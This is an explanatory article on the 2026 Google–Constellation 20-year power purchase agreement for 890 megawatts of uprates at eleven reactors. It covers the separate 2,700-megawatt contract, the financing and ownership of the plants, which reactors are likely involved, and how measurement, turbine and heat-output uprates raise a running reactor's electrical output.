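# The 890-megawatt uprate of eleven Constellation reactors for Google

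## The October 2026 agreement and the terms needed to follow it

On October 6, 2026, Google and Constellation Energy announced a contract under which Google will buy 890 megawatts of electricity from nuclear reactors for 20 years. Constellation, a Maryland company, runs more nuclear plants than anyone else in the United States. It will supply the power by raising the output of 11 operating reactors at six plants in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The industry calls this an uprate, a change that lets an existing reactor produce more electricity. The contract is a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to buy a plant's output on agreed terms.

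Constellation puts its investment at more than $4.3 billion and expects to deliver the first uprate by 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). In *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (2026), Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of energy and power, says all the uprates are due by the end of 2032. The investment comes to roughly $4.8 million per added megawatt.

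Days before this agreement, Amazon signed a similar 20-year PPA that lets Constellation add 190 megawatts at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, and Google had recently agreed to support uprates of about 96 megawatts at two plants in Georgia. Data centers need power sooner than developers can build new plants, and a running reactor already has a site, staff and a grid connection. Miller (2026), in *Roundup*, a digest on the Illinois news site Capitol Fax, quotes a New York Times estimate that uprates could eventually add 6,000 to 8,000 megawatts nationwide. Google's contract would supply between a ninth and a seventh of that.

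### Two contracts, one of them for new power

News reports often give the deal's size as 3.6 gigawatts, which includes a second contract for Google to take 2,700 megawatts from Constellation for 15 years. The two contracts total 3,590 megawatts, and the added output from the uprates is 24.8 percent of that. The Reuters report, which ran in The Express Tribune as *Google enters massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy* (2026), puts the new share at about a quarter in its first sentence. Some headlines did not distinguish between the contracts. The headline of 鲍's *谷歌签下科技史上最大核能协议*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, presents all 3,590 megawatts as locked in for 20 years under a nuclear agreement, although the article itself separates the two contracts.

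The 2,700 megawatts need not come from nuclear plants. Google said the power is not tied to a specific source, The Express Tribune reports, and Constellation owns a large fleet of gas-fired plants as well as its reactors. The contract adds no new equipment. It gives Constellation a predictable income from existing plants, and the company argues that this income will keep them economically viable.

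That argument is stronger for later years than for the present. The price that PJM, the regional grid operator, pays plants to promise to be available has risen more than elevenfold since 2024, according to Reuters figures that 鲍 cites. An owner who can earn such prices has little reason to close a working plant. A 15-year contract protects that owner if prices fall again, which has some value for Constellation and perhaps for the grid, but it adds no megawatts in the meantime.

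Buyers sometimes purchase existing and new output in a single contract. Walmart agreed in June 2026 to buy about 176 megawatts from Constellation's Dresden plant in Illinois, of which an uprate will supply 30, or 17 percent (Constellation, 2026). Google's arrangement at least puts the added output in a separate contract, so outsiders can see how large it is.

The companies also agreed to look together for opportunities to develop new generation, storage and demand response (customers cutting their use when the grid is short of power), starting in PJM's region. This part is a framework for evaluating projects and commits neither side to a particular number of megawatts. Under a separate five-year technology agreement, Constellation will use Google Cloud and Google's Gemini AI tools to plan uprates, as Peterson Corio writes, and to manage shutdowns for plant servicing, as 鲍 reports.

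### Who invests, who buys and who owns

In an extract that Miller reprints, Crain's Chicago Business described Google as "bankrolling" the $4.3 billion upgrade and "funding" the $2 billion of it that falls in Illinois. Knapp (2026) wrote in *Google, Constellation strike 20-year nuclear power deal*, a report for the Jersey Vindicator, that Google was helping to finance the work. These accounts have a basis in the announcement, in which Peterson Corio described an agreement "to fund nuclear reactor uprates."

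Constellation is making the investment, and it has to buy the turbines and pay the crews before the extra power exists. Google has committed to buying that power, and under an ordinary power purchase agreement (PPA) a buyer pays as the plant delivers. Elsewhere, Peterson Corio uses the more exact term "anchor customer," meaning that Google's promise to buy gives Constellation enough certainty about future revenue to justify spending the money now. Knapp explains the mechanism the same way a few lines after the word "finance."

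The difference between funding construction and promising to buy electricity matters most when a project runs late or over budget. A company that funds construction loses money on an overrun, while one that has only promised to buy electricity usually waits for it as the plant's owner covers the extra cost. Google and Constellation may have agreed to share some of that risk, but they have not published the contract.

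Some of the capital may come from the federal government. On October 27, three weeks after the Google announcement, Constellation announced on its news page, *Powering America's Clean and Reliable Energy Future*, that the US Department of Energy had conditionally committed to lend it up to $5 billion for uprates. The maximum is more than the whole investment in the Google uprates, but Constellation has other uprates under way, and the notice does not assign the loan to particular plants. Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, had presented the Google deal as a model "funded by private entities." A federal loan would qualify that description, because the government would carry the risk that Constellation could not repay it.

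Google gets electricity under the PPA, but the plants stay with their present owners. Constellation is not the sole owner of every plant, so the announcement's phrase "Constellation-owned" is slightly imprecise. At Salem in New Jersey, Constellation holds 43 percent and the energy company PSEG holds the other 57 percent, according to Knapp.

The companies have not disclosed the contract price. If the added 890 megawatts run 90 percent of the time, they yield about 7 million megawatt-hours a year (a megawatt-hour is one megawatt sustained for one hour), or about 140 million over 20 years. The $4.3 billion construction cost divided by that output is about $31 per megawatt-hour. That excludes interest, fuel, operating costs and profit, so the price would have to be well above $31 if the contract alone had to pay for the uprates.

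Peterson Corio also does not specify what Google gets for each megawatt. A nuclear plant in PJM can sell up to three things: energy, capacity (the promise to be available when the grid is short) and environmental attributes (certificates that let a buyer claim emissions-free power). Constellation said in June that Walmart is buying all three from Dresden. If Google's contract leaves one out, Constellation can sell it to another buyer, and Google's price would cover only the other two.

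The starting date is unclear too. The 20 years might begin separately for each reactor as its uprate is finished, or on one date for all of them. *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*, an American Nuclear Society report on what the company's executives told investors in the summer, may offer a clue. The executives described new PPAs of 15 to 20 years, all beginning between 2029 and 2032, and the report gives a figure of roughly 890 megawatts in connection with them. Dominguez named only Walmart among the customers. The match with Google's 890 megawatts suggests, but does not establish, that these are the same megawatts. If they are, the first uprate could be running in 2028, before Google's purchases start.

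### From heat to electricity

A nuclear reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms in its fuel. Each split releases neutrons that split other atoms, and the energy heats the metal rods that hold the fuel. Water flowing past the rods carries the heat away. The heat makes steam, which spins a turbine connected to a generator. A condenser cools the spent steam back into water, and pumps send the water round again.

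Google's 890 megawatts are measured as electrical output (MWe), the electricity a unit sends out. This is about a third of the unit's thermal power (MWt), the heat its reactor produces, because most of the heat never becomes electricity. A reactor that produces 3,000 MWt sends out around 1,000 MWe, and most of the other 2,000 megawatts go into a river, a lake or the air above a cooling tower.

The relation between the two is simple:

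electrical output = thermal power × efficiency

An operator who wants more electricity can raise either the reactor's heat output or the plant's efficiency. In the 3,000 MWt reactor, one percent more heat is 30 MWt, which gives another 10 MWe at an efficiency of one third. The operator can get the same 10 MWe without extra heat by installing a better turbine that raises the efficiency from 33.3 to 33.7 percent. This second kind of change is an efficiency upgrade, and a single project may combine it with an increase in heat.

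The 890 MWe Constellation has promised averages about 81 MWe per reactor across the 11 reactors. If all of it came from extra heat, by the same arithmetic each reactor would have to produce an average of about 240 MWt more than it does now. Better turbines reduce the extra heat needed, and the actual gains differ from plant to plant.

American power reactors come in two designs, and the 11 include both. In a boiling water reactor (BWR), the cooling water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam goes directly to the turbine. The design needs less machinery, but the steam carries some radioactivity, so the operator has to shield the turbine and restrict access to it. LaSalle, in Illinois, has two BWRs.

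A pressurized water reactor (PWR) keeps its cooling water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, so the water stays liquid even at more than 300 degrees Celsius. Pumps push this water through thousands of thin tubes inside large vessels called steam generators. Water in a second loop surrounds the tubes and boils, and its steam drives the turbine. The water that touched the fuel never reaches the turbine. Braidwood, also in Illinois, has two PWRs.

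The parts an uprate can involve depend on the reactor's design. The companies' announcement lists turbines, steam generators and digital control systems among the equipment that uprates modernize. All 11 reactors have turbines, but only the PWRs have steam generators, where any additional heat has to cross the tube walls before it can make steam. In a BWR, additional heat increases the amount of steam leaving the reactor vessel itself.

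### The regulator and the grid operator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, sets a maximum thermal power in each operating license. It limits heat because the fuel and cooling systems must withstand it, including in an accident. A reactor keeps producing heat for days after it shuts down, and the higher its power was beforehand, the more heat must be removed.

An operator needs a license amendment, a formal NRC change to its operating license, to run a reactor above its licensed heat limit. The NRC sorts these increases into three classes by size, from under 2 percent to about 20 percent. An efficiency upgrade doesn't raise the licensed heat, so it needs no such amendment. The NRC doesn't consider Google's contract in its safety review or regulate what Google pays.

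The NRC also decides how long a reactor may run. Dresden's two working BWRs came online in 1970 and 1971. The agency renewed their licenses in December 2025, and they now expire in 2049 and 2051, according to ANS's *Constellation, Walmart sign PPA for Dresden*. A buyer who signs for 20 years of output depends on license renewals as well as on the uprates.

PJM operates the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., an area with 67 million people, and keeps supply and demand in balance from moment to moment. It owns no power plants, but it runs the markets where plants sell their energy and an auction where they sell capacity ahead of time. Output from the uprates will flow into this shared network, where nobody can trace it to a particular customer. Google's data centers will draw on the same mixture of nuclear, gas and other power as their neighbors. The contract determines who pays Constellation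 for the added output and on what terms.

Google and Constellation said their deal responds to a proposal by PJM's management, according to The Express Tribune. Under the proposal, data centers joining the grid would have to either bring their own power or accept that PJM may cut them off remotely when demand peaks. Because Google's data centers run day and night, added capacity is valuable as protection against being cut off, as well as for the electricity it produces. How much protection Google gets depends on PJM's final rule, including whether it counts added output from old reactors as power that a customer has brought.

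## Which eleven reactors are involved and how much each plant adds

Google and Constellation announced the number of reactors and their states but did not name the units. Press reports identify five of the six plants. Crain's Chicago Business, which Miller quotes, names Braidwood, Byron, LaSalle and Quad Cities in Illinois and puts their combined gain at 450 megawatts. Knapp names Salem in New Jersey and puts its gain at 97 megawatts. That leaves 343 of the 890 megawatts for Pennsylvania, where the plant is almost certainly Limerick, northwest of Philadelphia.

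| Plant | State | Reactors | Present output (MWe) | Constellation's stake | Added output (MWe) | Earlier increases in licensed heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braidwood | Illinois | 2 PWRs | 2,240 | 100% | part of 450 | 5% (2001), 1.6% (2014) |
| Byron | Illinois | 2 PWRs | 2,240 | 100% | part of 450 | 5% (2001), 1.6% (2014) |
| LaSalle | Illinois | 2 BWRs | about 2,300 | 100% | part of 450 | 5% (2000), 1.6% (2010) |
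| Quad Cities | Illinois | 2 BWRs | about 1,900 | 75% | part of 450 | 17.8% (2001) |
| Limerick | Pennsylvania | 2 BWRs | 2,317 | 100% | 343, by subtraction | 5% (1995 and 1996), 1.6% (2011) |
| Salem | New Jersey | 2 PWRs | about 2,300 | 43% | 97 | Unit 1: 2% (1986), 1.4% (2001); Unit 2: 1.4% (2001) |

The last column comes from the NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates*, which the agency last updated in May 2025. *Nuclear Engineering International* gives 1,120 MWe for each reactor at Braidwood and Byron, and Constellation gives up to 2,317 MWe for Limerick as a whole. The outputs for LaSalle, Quad Cities and Salem are estimates. They start from the heat each reactor is allowed to produce, as implied by the NRC's figures, and assume that about 33 percent of it becomes electricity, as at Limerick. The same method gives about 1,200 MWe for each Braidwood and Byron reactor, so the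 1,120 MWe figure may be somewhat out of date.

Constellation owns four of the plants outright. MidAmerican Energy, an Iowa utility, has long owned the other 25 percent of Quad Cities. PSEG owns a majority of Salem and operates it.

The earlier uprates at these plants, listed in the table, total 2,887 MWt, or roughly 960 MWe, slightly more than the 890 MWe Google is now buying. The NRC approved them over 28 years, whereas Constellation plans to add the new capacity by the end of 2032.

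The 890 megawatts Constellation mentioned on its summer investor call match the uprate total by coincidence. ANS specifies that they come from existing generation, so their contract dates don't indicate when Google's purchases begin.

### Why the Pennsylvania plant is Limerick

The best evidence comes from the federal loan commitment of October 27. *Energy Department Announces $5 Billion Loan to Boost Nuclear Power* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) lists eight plants where Constellation plans uprates, and Limerick is the only one in Pennsylvania. The size also fits, since Constellation (2025) said in July 2025 that it was looking for customers to support another 340 megawatts at Limerick, which is within 3 megawatts of the remainder.

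Constellation has two other nuclear plants in the state, and neither fits. One is Crane, the former Three Mile Island Unit 1, which the company is preparing to restart. Crane doesn't fit even though counting its single reactor instead of Limerick's would bring the total to exactly 11. The Google deal covers reactors that already run, and 343 megawatts would be 41 percent of Crane's expected 835, far more than any uprate could supply.

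The other is Peach Bottom, which has two boiling-water reactors. The NRC approved a 12.4 percent increase in each reactor's heat output in 2014 and another 1.66 percent in 2017, so Constellation has already made most of the increase possible there.

Limerick has not had an increase on that scale. Its most recent one was a measurement uncertainty recapture uprate (MUR), which relies on measuring reactor power more precisely. It added 57 MWt per reactor, or about 38 MWe for the whole plant, a ninth of what Constellation now plans. Even so, the review took just over a year. The NRC's *Limerick 1 and 2 Approved Power Uprate Application Information* lists the application in March 2010, followed by 11 supplements and approval in April 2011.

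The new gain works out to 172 MWe per reactor, or about 15 percent. If it all came from producing more heat, each reactor would need roughly 520 MWt more. That would make it an extended power uprate (EPU), the NRC's class for increases above 7 percent. This classification is inferred from the size of the increase, because neither company used the term for Limerick when announcing the deal.

Peach Bottom's history strengthens the inference. Its reactors had almost the same early uprates as Limerick's, a 165 MWt increase in the 1990s and then one of 56 MWt. Two later uprates at Peach Bottom added 502 MWt per reactor. Repeating those at Limerick would add about 331 MWe across the plant at its present efficiency, leaving only about 12 MWe to come from better turbines.

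### Average gains and the division of Illinois's 450 megawatts

The average gain per reactor is about three times as large in Pennsylvania as in the other two states. The six plants have 12 reactors but the deal covers 11, so these averages depend on which state the excluded reactor is in.

| State | Added output (MWe) | Reactors at the plants | Average if all take part (MWe) | Average if one does not (MWe) |
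|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 450 | 8 | 56 | 64 |
| Pennsylvania | 343 | 2 | 172 | 343 |
| New Jersey | 97 | 2 | 49 | 97 |

Each added megawatt also costs less in Illinois. Crain's reports $2 billion for the state, or $4.4 million per added megawatt. That leaves at least $2.3 billion for Limerick and Salem, or $5.2 million per megawatt.

The Illinois average of 56 MWe is around 5 percent of a reactor's present output. An increase of that size could come from a stretch power uprate (SPU), which raises the reactor's heat output by about 2 to 7 percent within the plant's existing design capacity, or from new turbines. But the increases probably differ widely between plants. The companies have not published figures for each plant, and the best clue is a project that Constellation started before the Google deal.

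That project is at Braidwood and Byron, where Constellation announced that it would replace the main turbines with more efficient ones, and first expected to gain 135 megawatts. A later Constellation factsheet (2025) raises this to 158 megawatts, for $800 million. The Miami Herald reports that work at Byron began in March. The gain across the two plants' four reactors averages about 40 megawatts, or 3.5 percent, per reactor. New turbines alone can produce a gain of that size, so these are probably efficiency upgrades.

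It isn't clear whether the 158 megawatts are part of Google's 450. The federal loan allows a rough check, because it covers all the Illinois plants in the Google deal. The Department of Energy expects nearly 1,100 megawatts from the loan's eight plants. Google's Illinois and Pennsylvania uprates account for 793 of these and Amazon's Calvert Cliffs deal for 190. Uprates at Dresden and at Clinton, in Illinois, add another 30 each. According to World Nuclear News' *US government loan to support Constellation uprates* (2026), a contract with Meta supports the Clinton uprate.

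These add up to 1,043 megawatts. If the 158-megawatt turbine project were entirely separate from Google's 450 megawatts, the total would be 1,201, well over the department's figure. So most of the 158 megawatts are probably part of the Google deal, although Constellation planned them without Google.

On that assumption, about 290 megawatts remain for LaSalle and Quad Cities. Quad Cities has less room than LaSalle to increase its heat output. The NRC approved a 17.8 percent increase there in 2001, which caused equipment trouble, and the largest single increase on the agency's list is 20 percent. But Quad Cities has never had an MUR, and one of 1.6 percent would add about 31 MWe across its two reactors.

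LaSalle would then have to supply some 260 MWe, about 11 percent more than it produces now, which suggests an EPU there as well. LaSalle's earlier increases were almost the same size as Limerick's, so it has room for one. This split is much less certain than the figure for Limerick, because new turbines at Quad Cities, or more heat from the reactors at Braidwood and Byron, would reduce what LaSalle has to contribute.

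These totals are also still planned figures. World Nuclear News notes that the loan commitment is not a final decision by Constellation to proceed with any individual uprate.

### Whether Salem gains 97 megawatts or 226

The 97 megawatts at Salem could be the whole plant's gain, about 4 percent of its present output. It could also be Constellation's 43 percent share of a gain of about 226 megawatts, or 10 percent of present output. PSEG, which operates the plant, has not publicly confirmed either reading.

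The contract is the main reason to think that the 97 megawatts listed for Salem are only Constellation's share of the plant's gain. Co-owners of a power plant normally divide its output in proportion to their stakes, and Constellation needs all 97 megawatts to reach the 890 it has promised Google. If the whole plant gained only 97, Constellation's share would be 42, and it would need the other 55 from PSEG, either by buying them or by paying for the whole project and keeping the whole gain. Such an arrangement is possible, but the companies have not announced one. Constellation also tends to count Salem by its stake. ANS's account of the company's operating results, for example, refers to "Constellation's share of Salem."

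The wording of the announcements suggests that the 97 megawatts is Salem's whole increase, not just Constellation's share. Knapp writes that the upgrades will add 97 megawatts "at Salem" and doesn't mention a share. Peterson Corio writes that the uprates will add 890 megawatts to the PJM grid. If 97 were only Constellation's share, the uprates would add about 1,019 megawatts, and the companies would be understating their project by 129 megawatts.

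A 10 percent gain would also be unusual for Salem's kind of reactor, a large Westinghouse PWR with four cooling loops. The largest single increase in heat output on the NRC's list for this design is 7 percent, at Millstone 3 in Connecticut. But Constellation expects new turbines to add about 3.5 percent at Braidwood and Byron, which have the same basic design. Both improvements together would give slightly more than 10 percent, so the larger figure is ambitious but feasible.

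The contract seems the better guide, because a seller has to know how many megawatts it is entitled to sell, while a press announcement can be imprecise about who owns them. The plant's total is therefore slightly more likely to be 226 megawatts than 97. New turbines or a small SPU could supply 97 megawatts, but 226 would probably require both more heat and new turbines.

It is also unclear whether the 450 megawatts in Illinois include Quad Cities' full gain or only Constellation's 75 percent share. If the plant gains about 31 MWe, MidAmerican's quarter is about 8 MWe, so the uncertainty is smaller here.

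### The twelfth reactor

Google and Constellation have not said which of the 12 reactors is outside the deal. It must be at Salem or in Illinois, because if it were at Limerick, the other reactor there would have to supply all 343 megawatts of the plant's added capacity. That would be a 30 percent increase, 1.5 times the largest uprate on the NRC's list.

According to Canary Media's *The DOE announces $5B loan to Constellation for nuclear uprates*, the federal loan covers all 15 reactors at the eight plants on the department's list. The list includes every plant in the Google deal except Salem, so Constellation appears to plan work on all ten reactors at the deal's other plants. The eleventh would then be one of the reactors at Salem.

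But the loan also covers work that Google isn't buying, so a reactor could be in the loan and outside the Google deal. One of the Byron reactors is a plausible candidate. Constellation began work at Byron in March 2026 and had expected the first extra output from the turbine project as early as that year, while the first uprate under Google's contract is due in 2028. If Constellation has already finished one Byron reactor, or will finish it well before 2028, it may have left that reactor out of the deal. Counting the reactor's 40 or so megawatts separately would also raise the 1,043 megawatts to 1,083, closer to the department's "nearly 1.1 gigawatts," though the department's figure is too rough to prove anything.

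Identifying the eleven reactors depends partly on whether the 97 megawatts at Salem are the full gain or only Constellation's share. If they are Constellation's share, the full gain is 226 megawatts, both Salem reactors are almost certainly in the deal, and the missing one is in Illinois. Getting 226 megawatts from one Salem reactor would raise its output by about 20 percent, nearly three times the largest increase in heat that the NRC has listed for the design. So if only one Salem reactor takes part, 97 megawatts is almost certainly the full gain, about 8 percent of that reactor's output.

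## How a running reactor is made to produce more electricity

Electrical output is thermal power times efficiency, so whatever each plant gains has to come from raising one or both. Suppose an operator raises a reactor's thermal power Q by ΔQ and the plant's efficiency η by Δη. Then

gain in output = (η × ΔQ) + (Q × Δη) + (ΔQ × Δη)

The term η × ΔQ is the electricity that the added heat yields at the original efficiency, and Q × Δη is the electricity gained by converting the original heat more efficiently. The product ΔQ × Δη is small and matters only when a project changes both the heat and the efficiency.

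A unit licensed for 3,500 MWt with an efficiency of 33.5 percent is a useful example because it is about the size of a reactor at LaSalle or Limerick.

| Change | Thermal power (MWt) | Efficiency | Output (MWe) | Gain (MWe) | Heat left over (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,500 | 33.5% | 1,172.5 | – | 2,328 |
| Efficiency upgrade of one percentage point | 3,500 | 34.5% | 1,207.5 | 35 | 2,293 |
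| 1.65% MUR | 3,558 | 33.5% | 1,191.8 | 19 | 2,366 |
| 5% SPU | 3,675 | 33.5% | 1,231.1 | 59 | 2,444 |
| 12% EPU | 3,920 | 33.5% | 1,313.2 | 141 | 2,607 |
| Efficiency upgrade, MUR and EPU together | 3,985 | 34.5% | 1,374.7 | 202 | 2,610 |

The combined project adds about 7 MWe more than its three parts would separately, mainly because the improved turbine also converts the added heat into electricity.

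The table uses the same efficiency for converting the added heat to electricity as for the original heat, which is close to what plant owners expect. At Peach Bottom, an increase from 3,951 to 4,016 MWt added about 20 MWe per reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Uprates for Peach Bottom units*. At 33.5 percent efficiency, the same increase would add 22 MWe.

### More electricity from the same heat

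No engine can turn all its heat into work. In a typical American reactor, steam reaches the turbine at about 285 degrees Celsius (558 kelvin) and condenses at about 40 degrees (313 kelvin). Thermodynamics limits any engine working between those temperatures to an efficiency of 1 − 313/558, or 44 percent. Nuclear plants reach about 33 or 34 percent, and an efficiency upgrade recovers a little of the difference.

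Most of the recoverable loss is in the turbine. Steam expands through rows of blades, first in a high-pressure turbine and then in two or three larger low-pressure ones. Some steam leaks past the blade tips, and some of its energy is lost to friction. The steam is still moving fast when it leaves the last row, so it carries unused energy into the condenser. New rotors (the shafts with their blades) have tighter seals and blade shapes refined with computer models of the flow. They often also have longer blades in the last row, which give the steam a wider exit so that it leaves more slowly.

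Nuclear steam is also wet. Most reactors deliver steam at the boiling point, so droplets form as soon as it expands. A coal plant heats its steam far above the boiling point, which keeps it dry through much of the turbine. The droplets in nuclear steam drag on the turbine blades and erode them. By an old rule of thumb, each percent of moisture lowers the efficiency of a row of blades by about one percent. Plants therefore pass the steam through a moisture separator between the high-pressure and low-pressure turbines, and many add a reheater that warms it with a little fresh steam. Better separators and reheaters send drier steam to the low-pressure blades.

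The condenser sets the lower temperature. Cooling it by 5 degrees would raise the 44 percent limit by 0.9 percentage points, though a real turbine would gain less. An owner can get part of that gain by fitting new tubes, or just by keeping the old ones clean.

A new generator improves efficiency much less, because large generators already convert about 99 percent of the turbine's work into electricity. Owners replace or rewind generators to handle a higher output.

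The reactor in the example produces 3,500 MWt both before and after the upgrade, because none of this changes what happens inside it. The plant now converts 35 megawatts more of that heat into electricity instead of releasing it into a river or lake.

Constellation's turbine project at Braidwood and Byron is of this kind. Crews are to do the work in stages during scheduled refueling outages, according to World Nuclear News' *Reprieved Illinois plants to be uprated*. Each of the four reactors is licensed for 3,645 MWt, so raising efficiency by one percentage point adds about 36 MWe. The planned gain of roughly 40 MWe per reactor would require an increase of about 1.1 points.

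The turbine project leaves the reactor alone but still costs about $5.1 million per megawatt, slightly more than the average for the Google uprates. An owner might have spent some of that money anyway. EPRI's *Facilitating Power Uprates at Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), a guide from the power industry's research institute, advises owners to combine uprates with replacements that aging equipment already needs, so that one budget covers both.

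Efficiency upgrades also make it risky to guess an uprate's type from its size in megawatts. ANS reasoned that the 30 MWe planned at Dresden falls in the range of an MUR because it is about 1.6 percent of the plant's capacity. The uprate may be an MUR, but better turbines could also add 30 MWe by raising the plant's efficiency by about half a percentage point.

### How a better flow meter adds output

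An operator has to know how much heat the reactor is producing in order to stay within its license. Neutron detectors follow changes in power quickly, but they need regular calibration against something more dependable. For this the operator uses a heat balance, a calculation based on the water that the heat turns into steam:

thermal power = feedwater flow × rise in enthalpy + corrections

Feedwater is the water that pumps return to the reactor or steam generators to be boiled. Enthalpy is the energy each kilogram of water or steam carries, including the energy needed to push it along at pressure. If 1,940 kilograms of water enter every second and each kilogram gains 1.8 megajoules by the time it leaves as steam, the water absorbs about 3,500 megawatts.

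The corrections are small. Bret Boman, an engineer at the reactor supplier AREVA, worked them out for Davis-Besse, a PWR in Ohio. The plant's four main coolant pumps add about 20 megawatts of heat to the water, which the operator must subtract because it doesn't come from the fuel. Less than one megawatt escapes through the equipment's surfaces. Kelavić and Avsec (2024), writing about the Krško plant in Slovenia, describe the heat balance in a PWR's second water loop as the most accurate measure of its power.

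If the feedwater flow reading is one percent too high, the calculated reactor power is also about one percent too high. The traditional meter is a venturi, a narrowed length of pipe in which water speeds up and its pressure drops. The size of the pressure drop indicates the flow. But deposits can build up in the venturi and make it read high, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. The operator then believes the reactor is at its power limit when it is below it, and the plant loses output.

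American regulations used to allow for such errors with a fixed margin. Plant owners had to analyze emergency cooling assuming that the reactor had been running at 102 percent or more of its licensed power, a requirement that the NRC (1999) attributed to instrument error. Owners commonly used the same 2 percent margin in other accident analyses. The NRC relaxed the rule in 2000, and since then owners who can show that their instruments are more accurate have been able to use a smaller margin and apply for a higher power limit.

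The arithmetic for Limerick, from the NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2011), shows where the extra power came from:

before: 3,458 MWt × 1.02 = 3,527 MWt

after: 3,515 MWt × 1.0031 = 3,526 MWt

New meters cut the uncertainty in each reactor's measured power to about 0.31 percent. The owner could then raise the power limit by 57 MWt and still keep the highest power the reactor might actually be producing just within the 3,527 MWt that its accident analyses of radiation doses already covered. The reactor does produce more heat after an MUR, which uses up a margin that was needed only because the heat could not be measured precisely enough.

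The meters that make this possible use sound. Two devices on opposite sides of the pipe send pulses to each other along a slanting path, and a pulse travels faster with the flow than against it. The difference between the two travel times is proportional to the water's speed, according to Sensia, which makes such meters under the Caldon name. For a path of length L at an angle θ to the pipe, water moving at speed v, and sound traveling at speed c,

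difference in travel time ≈ 2 × L × v × cos θ / c²

The difference in travel time is about 3 millionths of a second if the path is 0.6 meters long at 45 degrees, the water moves at 5 meters per second and sound travels at 1,200. To be accurate within 0.3 percent, the meter has to time this difference to within about 9 billionths of a second. A computer combines the water's speed and density with the pipe's cross-section to calculate the mass of water flowing per second. The meter also uses the pulses to measure the water's temperature, because the speed of sound depends on it.

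Better meters recover most, but not all, of the 2 percent. Boman (2007), in *Davis Besse Heat Balance Uncertainty Calculation*, combined the errors of all the instruments by squaring each one's effect on the calculated power, adding the squares and taking the square root. With an uncertainty of 0.29 percent in the flow, the uncertainty in the reactor's power was 0.369 percent, which left 1.63 percent for the uprate. By the same method, a perfect flow meter would still have left about 0.23 percent from the other instruments, mostly those that measure the steam.

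The gain also depends on confidence in the meter's accuracy. In January 2004 the NRC allowed the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska to raise its power limit from 1,500 to 1,524 MWt. Westinghouse then warned the owner that the plant's ultrasonic meter, a different make from Limerick's, might be inaccurate. The owner asked the NRC to restore the old limit, and the NRC did so that May, before the plant had used the increase, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

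Most of the plants in Google's deal have already had a measurement uncertainty recapture (MUR) uprate and have little left to gain this way. LaSalle, for example, went from 3,489 to 3,546 MWt using the same kind of meter as Limerick, according to the NRC. Salem's MUR raised its power by only 1.4 percent, so it might gain another 0.3 percent. That gain and a first MUR at Quad Cities would supply about 4 percent of the 890 megawatts.

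### Where the extra heat comes from

A larger increase requires splitting more uranium atoms every second. An operator can easily raise a reactor's power by withdrawing control rods, which absorb neutrons. It is harder to sustain the higher power until the next refueling outage without overheating any part of the fuel.

In the example of a 12 percent EPU, the extra 420 MWt comes to 294,000 megawatt-days of heat over a two-year operating cycle with about 700 days at full power. Splitting about one gram of atoms releases one megawatt-day of heat, so the reactor would have to split roughly 300 kilograms more. According to the NRC's *Power Uprates for Nuclear Plants*, the owner can provide for this by loading uranium slightly more enriched in the easily split uranium-235, or by replacing more of the old fuel at each outage.

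A core with more fresh fuel is harder to control at the start of the cycle, when it has far more uranium-235 than it needs. Fuel designers counter this with burnable poisons, materials that absorb neutrons but gradually lose that ability as the uranium is used up.

The heat also has to come from the right places. Fuel bundles near the center of a core tend to run hotter than those at the edge, and the safety limits apply to the hottest ones:

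power of hottest bundle = peaking factor × average power per bundle

Suppose the hottest fuel bundle produces 1.50 times the average power and is already at its limit. If designers rearrange the fuel so that this factor falls to 1.34, the average can rise by 12 percent without increasing the hottest bundle's power. According to EPRI, an extended power uprate raises the core's average power density but flattens the distribution, so no bundle exceeds its permitted power. More bundles therefore run near their limits, which leaves operators less flexibility.

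An SPU uses the same methods on a smaller scale. The plants' builders generally included generous margins, which often allow a few percent more heat. The owner mostly changes instrument settings, such as the power level at which the reactor shuts down automatically, and replaces few large components. According to *Nuclear Power Uprates* (Davis, 2014), the first American uprate of the modern kind was an SPU at Calvert Cliffs in 1977. It raised each reactor's power from 2,560 to 2,700 MWt, or 5.5 percent, about two years after the first reactor entered service.

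Owners have already used much of this margin at Limerick, LaSalle, Braidwood and Byron, which have each had an increase of about 5 percent. Limerick's first reactor, for example, went from 3,293 to 3,458 MWt, according to the NRC. Another 5 percent at any of these plants would still be in the size range of an SPU, but the equipment might not have enough margin left. Besides their MURs, one of Salem's reactors has had only a 2 percent increase and the other has had none, so that plant may still have most of its original margin.

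### Limits in boiling water reactors

Boiling water reactors (BWRs) have generally been uprated more than pressurized water reactors (PWRs). According to EPRI, by 2023 the average American BWR had reached 114 percent of its original licensed heat output, and the average PWR had reached 106 percent.

Operators can raise the power of a boiling water reactor (BWR) by pumping water through the core faster, with the control rods left in place. Some of the water boils as it rises through the core. Faster flow sweeps the steam bubbles out sooner, and liquid water takes their place. Liquid water slows neutrons better than steam does, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, so the power rises. EPRI reports that BWRs have been able to reach 120 percent of their original power this way, within the maximum flow in the license and without major changes to the reactor system. The NRC had approved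 a standard method for analyzing these uprates in BWRs, but owners of pressurized water reactors (PWRs) had no equivalent.

The fuel sets one limit. A thin film of water normally covers the rods in the upper part of a BWR bundle, and if the bundle produces too much heat the film dries out and the metal overheats. Engineers track the danger with the critical power ratio:

critical power ratio = bundle power at which the film would dry out / actual bundle power

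The ratio has to stay above 1, with some allowance for error. If a bundle's power rises by 12 percent and nothing else changes, a ratio of 1.45 falls to 1.29. Spreading power more evenly across the core or improving the bundle design can raise it part of the way back. The allowance depends on how well engineers can predict the power of each bundle, and at one stage the NRC added a penalty to the limit for large uprates because it doubted those predictions.

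Steam flow also limits how much a reactor's power can be raised. The steam dryer, a large metal assembly at the top of the reactor vessel, removes droplets before the steam goes to the turbine. When more steam passes through the same openings, the dryer can vibrate enough to crack.

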